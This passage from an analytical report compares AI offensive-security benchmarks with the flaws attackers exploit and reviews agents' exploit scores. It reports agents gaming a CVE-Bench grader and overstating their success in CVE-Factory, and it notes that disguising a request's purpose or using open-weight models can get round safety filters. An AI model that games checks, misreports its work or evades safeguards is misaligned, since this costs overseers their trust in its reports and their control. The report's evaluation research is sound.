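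CVE-Bench's largest gap is that it contains no edge devices, such as firewalls and VPNs. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found that these were the most frequently targeted technologies in 2025, ahead of content management systems. CyberScoop, also using VulnCheck's data, reports that edge devices made up 191 (28%) of the 672 products affected by newly exploited vulnerabilities.

Most edge devices run proprietary software, which CVE-Bench's open-source filter excludes. The same filter excludes FortiWeb, SonicWall's gateway, SharePoint, CrushFTP and Trend Micro's Apex One, and therefore most of the simple flaws described in earlier sections. Benchmark builders have good reasons to leave out proprietary software, since they want other researchers to be able to download and run the tasks, and a vendor's licence may not allow redistribution.

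SEC-bench, CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench also use open-source code. ExploitGym's builders list Windows, iOS and Android among the targets they don't cover, so two of the platforms where attackers most need elaborate exploits, iPhones and Android phones, are missing as well. (Its Linux tasks are still relevant to Android, whose kernel is a version of Linux.)

Leaving out proprietary products probably doesn't make known flaws much easier or harder to exploit. Many edge devices have a web console, and a path traversal or missing login check in that console works much as it would in an open-source application. But leaving them out likely makes new flaws easier to find in a benchmark's zero-day setting than in a commercial appliance. Anyone can read the source code of WordPress, and language models have presumably seen a lot of it in training. To examine a firewall, a researcher may have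 to extract its software from the device and work without the source code.

That advantage is smaller in CVE-Bench than in the memory-corruption benchmarks. CVE-Bench gives agents the address of a running application but not its source code, so they have to explore it from outside. CyberGym provides the full source, even when the agent gets no description of the flaw. The amount of code limits how much this helps, since the median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines.

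### Far more memory corruption than attackers use

Four of the six benchmarks deal mainly with memory corruption, and they contain 2,646 of the 2,726 tasks (97%). The total counts some flaws twice because ExploitGym reuses part of CyberGym, but removing the duplicates would barely change the share. Memory corruption accounts for only about 31% of the mappings in MITRE's top ten for exploited flaws.

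Wang and colleagues justify CyberGym's focus by citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that memory-safety errors make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities. That figure doesn't conflict with the 31%, because the three companies were describing their own products, including browsers and an operating system, which contain a lot of C and C++. Attackers also exploit WordPress plugins, firewall consoles and file-transfer servers, where other mistakes are more common. The 70% figure is a good reason to study memory corruption in browsers and operating systems, but it doesn't make CyberGym representative of exploited flaws in general.

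The imbalance also exists partly because memory errors are easier to check for automatically. A sanitizer can detect thousands of them without anyone writing a separate test for each. No equivalent tool can detect, in any web application, whether a user has seen something they weren't supposed to. CVE-Bench required setting up each application and writing checks for it, which helps explain why it has 40 tasks while CyberGym has 1,507.

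The kind of program matters too. More than half of SEC-bench's flaws (115 of 200) come from just four projects:

| Project | What it does | Flaws in SEC-bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPAC | Processes video and audio | 43 |
| ImageMagick | Edits and converts images | 31 |
| mruby | Runs programs in the Ruby language | 21 |
| LibreDWG | Reads technical drawings | 20 |

Three of the four read complicated files. Attackers do exploit flaws in code that reads such files, as the Samsung and FORCEDENTRY cases show, but they also need a way to get a malicious file to that code on a victim's device. A benchmark task delivers the file directly. Lee and Brumley note that the target in ExploitGym's 520 tasks in ordinary programs is a small program written for fuzzing, which passes its input straight to the code under test. A real application may check or change the input first, or never use the faulty function.

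Wang and colleagues excluded mruby and similar interpreters from ExploitGym if the program already let an input run commands or open files. An agent could have passed those tasks by writing an ordinary script, without exploiting memory corruption. The researchers also removed comparable shortcuts from V8's test program. These exclusions make the tasks a better measure of skill at exploiting memory corruption, although a real attacker would use the shortcuts.

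ExploitGym's 193 Linux kernel tasks and 185 V8 tasks are closest to the exploit chains described earlier. In the kernel tasks, the agent starts with a restricted process on the machine and must gain kernel privileges, like an attacker who has already broken into a browser or app. The V8 tasks resemble the first step of an attack through a web page. The 2025 chain from Chrome to the Linux kernel needed both kinds of exploit.

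ExploitGym and ExploitBench don't require the agent to connect these steps, and even their hardest tasks cover only one stage of a browser attack. Both run V8 in a small stand-alone program, not inside Chrome, so an agent can succeed without escaping the sandbox around the browser's renderer.

The two benchmarks also differ in how realistic that one stage is. ExploitBench keeps all of V8's deployed defences on. ExploitGym's main experiments turn several off, including the randomised memory layout and V8's heap sandbox, and it repeats only the successful attacks with defences on. Success in the main experiments shows that an agent can exploit the flaw itself, but the same exploit might fail against the software people use. ExploitBench, however, gives agents the patch. ExploitGym withholds it by default and instead supplies an input that triggers the flaw, so each benchmark removes a different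 part of the work.

### Which benchmarks are easier and which are harder

CVE-Bench is easier overall than the full range of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. It consists mostly of simple web application flaws and has almost none of the memory corruption that makes up a substantial minority of exploited flaws. Its severity threshold also skews it towards flaws that can be exploited without an account or any action by the victim. It is probably about as hard as the simple flaws attackers use, at least when the agent has the CVE description. Without the description, the agent also has to find the flaw, which most attackers leave to others.

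BountyBench is probably close to CVE-Bench in difficulty, because its tasks also come from web applications. Companies often base bounties on how harmful a flaw is, so a large bounty doesn't necessarily mean the flaw was hard to exploit. BountyBench's detection tasks should be harder than its exploitation tasks for the same reason that CVE-Bench's zero-day setting is harder than its one-day setting.

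SEC-bench and CyberGym are difficult to compare with real attacks because they contain a harder kind of flaw than attackers typically use but set a much easier goal. Making a large C program crash in a particular place may well take more analysis than exploiting a missing login check, but the crash may give an attacker nothing, while the missing check gives them access. A low score on CyberGym could therefore make an agent look less capable of carrying out a typical attack than it is, and a high score could make it look more capable of exploiting memory corruption than it is.

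ExploitGym's vulnerabilities are harder to exploit than most of those attackers use, even with defences off, because every task requires the agent to turn a flaw into unauthorised code execution and nearly all the flaws are memory corruption. The easiest tasks are those in ordinary programs. With defences off, they may be about as hard as exploiting memory corruption in an older or poorly protected product, such as the Samsung image library, except that the agent does not have to deliver a file to the target.

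Of the six benchmarks, ExploitBench is the hardest compared with real attacks. Few of the flaws attackers exploit are in targets as well defended as V8, and few attackers could write V8 exploits themselves. An agent that solves the benchmark's tasks has a skill useful to the most capable spyware companies and governments. But an agent that fails all 41 tasks might still be able to attack a WordPress site or VPN gateway.

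The six benchmarks omit some combinations that attackers have used, such as the SonicWall chain, which involved no memory corruption. A benchmark with such chains would be harder than CVE-Bench, but its difficulty would be of a different kind from ExploitGym's. The six also omit memory corruption in edge devices, although CISA has listed recent cases in WatchGuard's firewall and Citrix's NetScaler. Some of these flaws may be much easier to exploit than a V8 bug with every defence enabled.

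## How AI agents score on simple and hard vulnerabilities

The newest results suggest that AI agents and people don't always find the same vulnerabilities difficult. For people, CVE-Bench's web flaws are the easiest, ExploitGym is harder, and ExploitBench is the hardest because its V8 bugs come with every defence turned on. Agents do score higher on CVE-Bench than on ExploitGym, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reportedly solved all of ExploitBench and less than half of ExploitGym.

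### Web flaws, from 13% to over 90%

*CVE-Bench* looked hard when it came out in March 2025. It tested three agent systems running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with up to 30 steps per task and five attempts at each. According to the paper's introduction, the best system, given a description of the flaw, solved 13% of the 40 tasks in at least one of its five attempts. The results section and conclusion instead give 13% without a description and 25% with one. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects published results, lists 10% (four tasks) without a description and 12.5% (five tasks) with one. The 12.5% rounds to the introduction's 13%, so the 25% looks like a mistake, but nothing in the *CVE-Bench* paper confirms this.

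The launch results partly reflect which flaws an existing tool could handle. The best system could run sqlmap, a public program that automatically tests for SQL injection and helps with reading the database. Reading the database made up 68% of the system's successes when it had no description of the flaw and 30% when it had one.

Agents also sometimes succeeded through an easier flaw than the intended one. In the payroll system, one agent received a description of an SQL injection on an inner page but found another in the login form. The builders thought the login flaw was easier to find and exploit because the login form is the way into the rest of the site.

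Scores rose quickly after that. According to *CyberEvolver*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reached 90% in February 2026. OpenAI didn't give the model the source code or descriptions of the flaws, so it had to find them by exploring the running application. OpenAI's version of the test covers 34 of the 40 tasks. If the other six are counted as failures, the model's score on the full benchmark would be about 77%.

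*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reports 97.5% on all 40 tasks, again without descriptions. The system runs several agents in parallel on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download. For comparison, the paper reports a score of 93.1% for GPT-5.6 on 34 tasks. With scores this high, CVE-Bench can hardly distinguish the best agents from one another.

These flaws have been public since mid-2024, though, and newer models were probably trained on descriptions or exploits of some of them. Some of the successes without a description may therefore reflect memorized training data more than discovery.

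### Passes that should have been failures

Some early successes on CVE-Bench were false. One of the benchmark's eight goals is to make the web server send a request to a forbidden address, and the original grader checked only whether a request arrived. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes a GPT-4o agent that kept passing a fairly complex task of this kind by contacting the address itself. Version 2.0 accepts requests only from the web application. The change affected three tasks and cut agents' success rates by up to 10%.

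The larger fault was in grading a kind of SQL injection in which an attacker infers a database's contents from how long it takes to respond. The old grader searched the database's log for an instruction to pause, which could appear there without ever running. To pass, agents must now retrieve data from a particular column. This change affected nine tasks and cut measured success by up to 32.5%.

*CyberEvolver* describes the figures before and after the corrections as results for SQL injection and for outbound requests, which suggests that they cover only the affected tasks. The effect on an agent's overall score would then be much smaller than 32.5%. A drop of 32.5 percentage points across the whole benchmark isn't possible, because the nine affected tasks are only 22.5% of the 40.

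Zhu and colleagues also fixed some individual tasks. Two had counted a failed login as a success, and the payroll system had let anyone open its administration page without a password.

GPT-5.3-Codex's 90% comes from version 1.0, before these corrections, but grading faults can't explain most of the improvement since 2025. A score of 90% on 34 tasks is about 31 successes. Even if all twelve tasks affected by the two main faults were among the 34, and the model passed every one of them falsely, it would still have solved about 55%. That is more than four times the best launch result without a description, which the same faults may also have inflated. The smaller corrections could lower the 55% a little further.

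### ExploitGym's three kinds of target

Agents have done much worse on ExploitGym. Wang and colleagues gave each agent one two-hour attempt at each task. The agent received an input that triggers a flaw and had to turn it into unauthorised code execution, with the main defences off. The researchers also had the model developers switch off the safety filters that would normally block such work.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All tasks (898) |
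|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (21%) | 38 (21%) | 12 (6%) | 157 (17%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (14%) | 27 (15%) | 22 (11%) | 120 (13%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7%) | 15 (8%) | 1 (1%) | 54 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 15 (2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 0 | 12 (1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (1%) | 3 (2%) | 0 | 7 (1%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (1%) | 0 | 0 | 4 (under 1%) |

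The three strongest models succeeded on about the same share of tasks in V8 as in ordinary programs. Wang and colleagues conclude that V8 is substantially harder to exploit, which matches the raw counts, but there were nearly three times as many tasks in ordinary programs. One possible reason for the similar rates is that V8's own sandbox was off. Another is that fuzzing found most of the flaws in ordinary programs, and some of those may be impossible to exploit. Within V8, agents succeeded more often on bugs that people had reported than on those found by fuzzing.

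Kernel tasks seem harder than other tasks. All the kernel's processes share one pool of memory, which makes the layout difficult to predict. Many kernel bugs depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a crash reveals little about what went wrong. But GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many kernel tasks as Mythos Preview, which did better on everything else, so the gap in difficulty varies by model.

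Some failures don't show that the exploit was too hard for the agent. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that the flaw was not exploitable. The time limit also restricted the strongest model, Mythos Preview, which kept finding exploits long after the two-hour mark when Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

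The table also leaves out attacks that worked through a flaw other than the assigned one. Mythos Preview gained unauthorised code execution in 226 tasks, 69 of them through a different vulnerability. GPT-5.5 did so in 210, including 90 through a different vulnerability. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw near the intended one. Wang and colleagues reasonably exclude these cases because they want to measure how well agents exploit a particular flaw. But a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, and when these attacks are included, the two models succeeded on 25% and 23% of the tasks.

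Mythos Preview's results also show that controlling a program is much harder than crashing it. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) cites a score of 83.1%, reported by the model's developer, on CyberGym, where an agent succeeds by causing a crash. On ExploitGym's tasks in ordinary programs, most of which reuse CyberGym's flaws, Mythos Preview got code execution through the intended flaw only 21% of the time. The two tests had different time limits and slightly different sets of flaws, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

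### How far agents got on V8 bugs

ExploitBench shows where agents get stuck. Lee and Brumley gave nine models the patch for each of 41 V8 bugs and up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. They ran each model three times on every bug and combined the results. The table gives the number of bugs on which each model reached each stage.

| Model | Reached the patched code | Triggered the bug | Some control in V8's memory area | Access beyond that area | Redirected the program | Ran its own code |
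|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

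Most models that gained some control inside V8's memory area could not escape it. Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have helped, because stalled runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. *Feyospace-v1* also reports that training its own models specifically on exploit development got them as far as control inside that area but no further.

The publicly available models' results depended heavily on the kind of bug. Several gained some control through type confusions in WebAssembly, but none did through bugs in the just-in-time compiler. Mythos Preview had 18 full successes, six through WebAssembly type confusions, nine through a set of older bugs, and three through compiler bugs, the kind that had stopped the weaker models.

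Experts' predictions about difficulty were also unreliable. In several cases, Mythos Preview got much further than experienced exploit researchers had expected agents to get. It completed one exploit by a route that Lee and the original exploit's author had discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably.

Mythos Preview solved 18 of the 41 bugs (44%), counting a bug as solved if any of three runs succeeded. On the bugs it solved, the median was two successful runs out of three. If the average was also about two thirds, one run per bug would have solved around 12 (29%). Each run cost $204 on average.

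The tools and prompts given to the models also affected the results. GPT-5.5 exploited one bug to run its own code when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's command-line tool instead of their standard set-up. When prompts urged the models on during a run, GPT-5.5 gained some control in V8's memory area on 22 bugs, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on only 8, down from 16.

### Newer models upset the ranking

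noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the model, relays results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The CVE-Bench figure below comes from *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, which calls the model simply GPT-5.6.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, 34 tasks without descriptions | 93.1% | not listed |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| V8 bugs disclosed from June to August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% |

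As noze points out, the highest of these scores come from a version without the safeguards that ordinary users face.

Web flaws remain the easiest for GPT-5.6 Sol. But both models did far better on ExploitBench than on ExploitGym, even though ExploitBench keeps V8's defences on, while a large majority of ExploitGym's tasks are in ordinary programs or the kernel. This doesn't mean that hardened browser engines are now easier to exploit than image libraries.

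The two benchmarks supply different information, and an unknown number of ExploitGym's tasks may be impossible. If noze's 42.4% covers the whole benchmark, Astra alone solved about 380 tasks. All the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments together solved 239, so some of the tasks that none of them solved were evidently difficult rather than impossible.

ExploitBench's bugs have also been public for longer, and write-ups exist for some of them. The benchmark's grader changes the memory layout between rounds, so an agent can't pass by copying an address from an old exploit. Lee and Brumley saw agents recall general techniques rather than whole exploits, but don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

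OpenAI's test on newer V8 bugs is a partial check on whether memorisation raises agents' scores. Security Affairs' *OpenAI Astra Brings Autonomous Zero-Day Exploitation to AI* says OpenAI designed the test to avoid overlap with the model's training data. Astra's score fell from 100% on ExploitBench to 39% on these bugs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 11.5%. Memorisation may explain part of the difference, but the newer bugs may also be harder, or the tests may differ in other ways. An agent that can exploit 39% of recent V8 bugs is still very capable, and Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the same tests.

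The same model's score on the same benchmark can vary. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 293 of 869 ExploitGym tasks, or 34%, while noze reports 30.3%. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* estimates that running the model on all 869 tasks for six hours each would cost $127,743, or about $147 per task. Few researchers can afford to repeat such a test many times, so many published scores probably come from a single run.

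### Results by kind of mistake

*FORGE* (2026) comes closer than these benchmarks to a clean comparison of vulnerability types, such as command injection and path traversal. It used AI agents to generate applications with known CVEs and then attack them. The agents attempted 603 CVEs and produced working applications for 424. They at least triggered the flaw in 409 of these, but fully compromised only 33.

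Most of the full compromises came from code injection, deserialization and command injection. *FORGE* did not count cross-site scripting, path traversal and two other categories as full compromises, however well the attack went, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that agents do best on the flaws people call simple. Agents fully compromised 10.5% of the 314 applications where the rules allowed it.

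So the breakdown partly reflects what the designers thought each kind of flaw could lead to. A path traversal may be easy to exploit and still give an attacker only one file. The applications were also generated for the experiment, and a small program written around one flaw probably has fewer distractions than real software. We therefore can't use the rates to estimate how often agents would exploit the same kinds of mistake in deployed products.

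*CVE-Factory* (2026) also reports results by CWE, but they measure how well agents rebuild CVEs as benchmark tasks, and a flaw that is easy to rebuild and test can still be hard to exploit. Agents succeeded more than 75% of the time with memory-safety flaws and 69.5% of the time with cross-site scripting, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect for exploitation.

The study also found that agents often overstated their success. They reported rebuilding 499 of 554 CVEs, but 187 of those 499 failed a manual check. Like the faults in CVE-Bench, these errors show that automated success counts need checking before anyone compares categories.

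### Flaws from CISA's catalogue

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested an agent on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, each with at least one planted weakness. They took eleven of the flaws from CISA KEV, a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Other machines had common application mistakes, poor configurations, reused passwords or recently disclosed flaws. The agent used an open-weight model from 2025. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, and counted an attempt as a success if the agent gained full administrator control of the machine.

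On the eleven machines with the CISA KEV flaws, the agent succeeded in 105 of 370 attempts, or 28%. On the other 22, it succeeded in 232 of 626, or 37%. These rates come from adding up the raw counts for each machine. (Some of the percentages that Guan and colleagues print are slightly higher because they leave out some attempts.)

Repeated failures on a few difficult machines pull both rates down. Giving each machine equal weight raises them to 36% for the CISA KEV group and 49% for the others. Two of the recently disclosed flaws in the second group are also in CISA KEV. Moving them to the first group changes the per-attempt rates to 31% and 36%, which narrows the gap by nearly half.

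This is weak evidence that flaws attackers use are harder for agents to exploit than other weaknesses. Within the original CISA KEV group, success ranged from 2% on one machine to 83% on another, and a different choice of eleven flaws could easily have reversed the result. Some machines also needed a second weakness for full control, so their success rates don't measure the difficulty of the catalogued flaw alone. But the study is evidence against assuming that a flaw will be easy for an agent to exploit just because attackers have used it and information about it is public.

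The agent succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts (61%) on the three machines with flaws disclosed after the model's training, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation for such results. The model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so these rates are little evidence of what the strongest agents could do on the same machines.

### Reweighting scores to match exploited flaws

A benchmark's overall score depends on its mix of tasks as well as on the agent's ability. Reweighting separates the two. We take the agent's success rate in each class of flaw, multiply it by that class's share of exploited flaws, and add the results:

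Expected success = (share of memory corruption × success on it) + (share of other flaws × success on them)

Suppose an agent exploits 90% of other flaws and 20% of memory-corruption flaws. These rates are only illustrative. In MITRE's top ten for exploited flaws, 31% of the mappings are memory corruption and 69% are not, which gives:

(0.31 × 20%) + (0.69 × 90%) = 6.2% + 62.1% = 68.3%

The same agent would score about 22% on a pooled benchmark in which 97% of tasks are memory corruption, roughly the proportion in the six benchmarks compared earlier. That is less than a third of its previous score, only because the mix of tasks is different.

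The result changes only moderately with the share of exploited flaws that involve memory corruption. If that share is 18%, near the minimum in MITRE's data, the result rises to 77.4%. If it is 35%, as in Google's count of zero-days in 2025, the result is 65.5%.

Targets that no benchmark covers create much more uncertainty. The six benchmarks leave out edge devices, Windows, iPhones and most proprietary business software. Suppose 40% of exploited flaws are in targets that no benchmark covers, and the 69/31 split holds for the rest. The covered flaws then contribute 0.6 × 68.3%, or 41.0%, to the agent's total. That total could range from 41.0%, if the agent fails on all the uncovered flaws, to 81.0%, if it succeeds on all of them.

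| Share of exploited flaws in uncovered targets | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| 20% | 54.6% | 74.6% |
| 40% | 41.0% | 81.0% |
| 60% | 27.3% | 87.3% |

The distance between the bounds always equals the uncovered share. Testing the agent on thousands more tasks from covered products would not narrow it.

We could narrow the range by assuming, for example, that the agent's success rate on the uncovered targets lies between its 20% on memory corruption and its 90% on other flaws. With 40% uncovered, the range becomes 49% to 77%. The assumption is plausible for a firewall's web console, which resembles other web applications, but risky for an iPhone, where an attack may need several exploits in sequence.

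### Why real scores can't simply replace the invented ones

It is tempting to put GPT-5.6's published scores into the formula. CVE-Bench gives 93.1% for web flaws, but there are at least three candidates for memory corruption:

| Source of the memory-corruption rate | Rate | Reweighted result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 88.6% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 73.6% |
| V8 bugs from June to August 2026 | 11.5% | 67.8% |

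The result changes by 21 percentage points depending on which test is used, even if we assume GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the same model and ignore uncovered targets.

The three scores don't measure success on memory corruption in general. Attackers exploit memory corruption in a wide range of products, but two of the scores cover only V8, and ExploitGym's flaws come mostly from fuzzing. CVE-Bench's 93.1% doesn't describe the other 69% of exploited flaws either, because it comes from web applications with critical flaws and OpenAI left out six of the tasks.

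The benchmarks also define success differently, from taking a website offline in CVE-Bench to code execution in ExploitGym. Adding their success rates together therefore mixes outcomes that differ from one vulnerability class to the next.

The studies also differ in budget and number of attempts. The 2025 CVE-Bench result counted the best of five attempts, Lee and Brumley combined three runs, and Wang and colleagues allowed one. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 20% chance of exploiting each flaw on every attempt would score 20% with one attempt, 49% with three and 67% with five. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, so the gain from extra attempts would usually be smaller, but scores based on different numbers of attempts still shouldn't be added together.

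Even results from the same company can change between reports. OpenAI notes in its preview card for GPT-5.6 that figures for older models may differ slightly from those it published before. The card also shows how performance changes with the amount of reasoning instead of giving a single score.

A sound calculation would require testing one agent on a random sample of exploited flaws from each class, with the same budget and number of attempts for every flaw. Success would also have to be measured comparably across tasks, for example by whether the agent gained the access that attackers gained through that flaw. Guan and colleagues' eleven machines are closer to this than the larger benchmarks, because the flaws come from CISA's catalogue and the agent has the same goal on every machine. But the researchers didn't choose the flaws at random, and eleven are too few to estimate a separate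 success rate for each class.

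## How the same vulnerability differs in a container and on a live target

If a benchmark contained the FortiWeb path traversal that attackers exploited in 2025, an agent would get the address of a firewall that certainly had the flaw, probably with a description of it, and nobody would be watching for intruders. A criminal would have to find an unpatched firewall, and its owner might notice the attack. But the criminal could also download a ready-made exploit, keep trying for months and give up on any firewall they couldn't break into. The flaw's CWE and severity score would be the same in both cases, so they don't reflect these differences.

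Researchers have measured a few of these effects by changing one feature of a test and keeping the rest the same. For others, the evidence is only indirect.

### Descriptions and hints

In the launch tests of *CVE-Bench*, giving agents a description of the vulnerability raised the best score by only one or five of the 40 tasks, depending on which of the conflicting published figures is right. In the 2024 GPT-4 experiment, descriptions raised the score by 80 percentage points, though the agent may have used them to look up public exploits.

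Vulnerability descriptions didn't help every agent. AutoGPT, a general-purpose system, solved more tasks without them because it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. The strongest recent agents have little to gain from descriptions on this benchmark, since they already score 90% or more without them.

Much smaller hints can also matter. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built artificial tasks in which an agent had to find a piece of information on a small network and use it later. They planned the experiment around 92 generated versions of the network. In some runs, the agent received a message that helped it tell the web services from the remote-login service. In matching runs, it received an uninformative message of the same length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found the information in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% with the uninformative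 message. The same hint made the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash less likely to find the information. We therefore can't use a hint's effect on one model to correct another model's score.

For known flaws, giving the agent a description is realistic, because attackers can read the same CVE record. The text of the record seems to matter more than its number. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 received only a CVE number, they wrote exploits that didn't match the actual software or type of flaw. Newer models may have memorized more. However, a benchmark's description also implies a guarantee that the target machine has the flaw, which is unrealistic.

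### Source code and crashing inputs

ExploitGym lets users withhold the description, the triggering input or both, but Wang and colleagues report no comparison of results with and without them. Nobody appears to have published a comparison for source code either, so we don't know how much any of these affect results. Source access probably matters most for flaws in commercial products, whose code attackers usually can't read.

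An agent given an input that crashes the program doesn't have to work out how to trigger the flaw, but some agents can do that themselves. Some of ExploitGym's flaws came without such an input, so Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write one and kept only the flaws for which it succeeded. They don't say how often it failed. The same model exploited the flaw in only 15 of the 898 tasks, so supplying the input removes the easier part of the job, at least for this model.

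### Finding the vulnerable machine

In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how agents handle several machines at once. They first gave seven models 17 tasks, each with one vulnerable web application. They then put most of the same applications into seven small networks without telling the agents how many were vulnerable. Two networks also contained fully patched copies of WordPress and Gitea, a program for hosting code, as distractions.

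The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.412 on the single applications and 0.263 on the networks, consistent with 7 successes out of 17 and 5 out of 19. The other three models that solved more than a couple of single applications also did worse on the networks. Harder flaws can't explain the decline, because the mix in the networks was slightly easier for people, judging by pass rates on a Chinese training platform.

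Liu and colleagues attribute the agents' worse results on networks to the patched machines, but their appendix lists no patched machines in five of the seven networks, including the one that the main text gives as its example of agents failing among harmless hosts. The step limit may matter more. Agents had up to 80 steps for a single application and 150 for a whole network, or 50 per vulnerable machine in a network with three. The experiment shows that agents did worse when they had to divide their effort, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having to tell vulnerable machines from safe ones.

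Finding vulnerable machines may take little effort for many real attackers. Criminals who exploit known flaws on a large scale first scan the internet for them with ordinary tools, so they don't need an AI agent to work out which machines are worth attacking.

### Protections and firewalls

The best evidence on defences comes from ExploitGym, where Wang and colleagues repeated each model's successful attacks with the main protections on. The table shows how many attacks succeeded with and without those protections.

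| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The other four models had 38 successes between them and lost all of them with protections on. Mythos Preview lost 71% of its successes, including just over half of its V8 exploits. GPT-5.5 lost 83%, including 24 of its 27 V8 exploits, but did better in the kernel. Because the losses varied by model and target, no single percentage describes how much harder protections make a flaw to exploit.

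The design exaggerates the effect somewhat. Agents don't succeed every time, so rerunning tasks that an agent has solved once will produce fewer successes even if nothing else changes. If Mythos Preview repeated its successes two thirds of the time, which is only a guess based on its ExploitBench results, a second run without protections would have produced about 105 successes. The drop from 105 to 45 is still large, at 57%.

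Web applications have a different kind of defence, the web application firewall, such as FortiWeb. Liu and colleagues placed three other firewalls, all free and widely used, in front of applications with simple known flaws. Each of the seven models had up to five attempts at each of the three tasks, and no attempt succeeded.

The firewalls probably reduced success, but we can't calculate by how much, because Liu and colleagues don't report results for the same applications without them. Three of the models had solved at most two of the 17 unprotected applications, so they might have failed even without firewalls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed on 59% of those applications. At that rate, it would fail three tasks in a row about 20% of the time with no firewall. The four stronger models together would fail all twelve attempts less than 1% of the time without firewalls, if their results were independent.

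Liu and colleagues also used 2025 models, several of them the cheaper versions, so their result is weak evidence that current agents can't get past a firewall. A firewall can itself have a flaw that lets attackers in, as FortiWeb did.

Neither experiment included people who watch for attacks and respond. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI penetration testing, observes that benchmarks built on CVEs test an agent's ability to understand and exploit a particular flaw more than its ability to explore an unfamiliar network or deal with an opponent. A defender who cuts off an intruder after the first failed attempt could make a simple flaw much harder to exploit, but nobody has measured this for the benchmarks discussed here.

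Attackers may also have to get past a model's safety filters, which were turned off for ExploitGym's main results. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of runs before the agent had used any tools, and the remaining runs made no progress towards an exploit. A criminal with an ordinary account would therefore get much less from the model than its score suggests. But the researchers used their standard prompts and didn't try to disguise the purpose of the work, as a criminal might. A criminal could also avoid the company's filters by using an open-weight model.

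### How much public exploit code works

Benchmarks give agents some help, but they also withhold other people's exploits, which real attackers use. ExploitGym blocks web access except for installing software, and it doesn't count a run as a success if the agent reproduced a known public exploit. These rules make sense for a test of skill, but someone who wants to break into a company has no reason to avoid copying.

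How much attackers gain by copying depends on whether usable code exists. The *2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the CVEs from 2025. VulnCheck also reports more than 48,000 new CVEs that year, so roughly 22% had some exploit code. The share with working code must be lower, because VulnCheck says much of the AI-generated code doesn't work or is fake.

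*Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck's researchers check such code by hand on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In earlier years they accepted about 51% of the repositories (project folders) presented as containing an exploit, and in 2026 they accepted about 45%. The most common reason for rejection was that the repository contained no exploit. Some were empty placeholders, some only checked whether a system was vulnerable, and many were AI-written summaries. The second most common reason was AI-generated code that looked like an exploit but didn't work.

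The 45% is a share of repositories, and the share of flaws with a working exploit could be higher or lower. A famous flaw may attract dozens of fakes and still have several good exploits. The reviewers also reject copies of other people's repositories, and some of those copies presumably work. GitHub supplies only 14% to 20% of the exploit code that VulnCheck tracks, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

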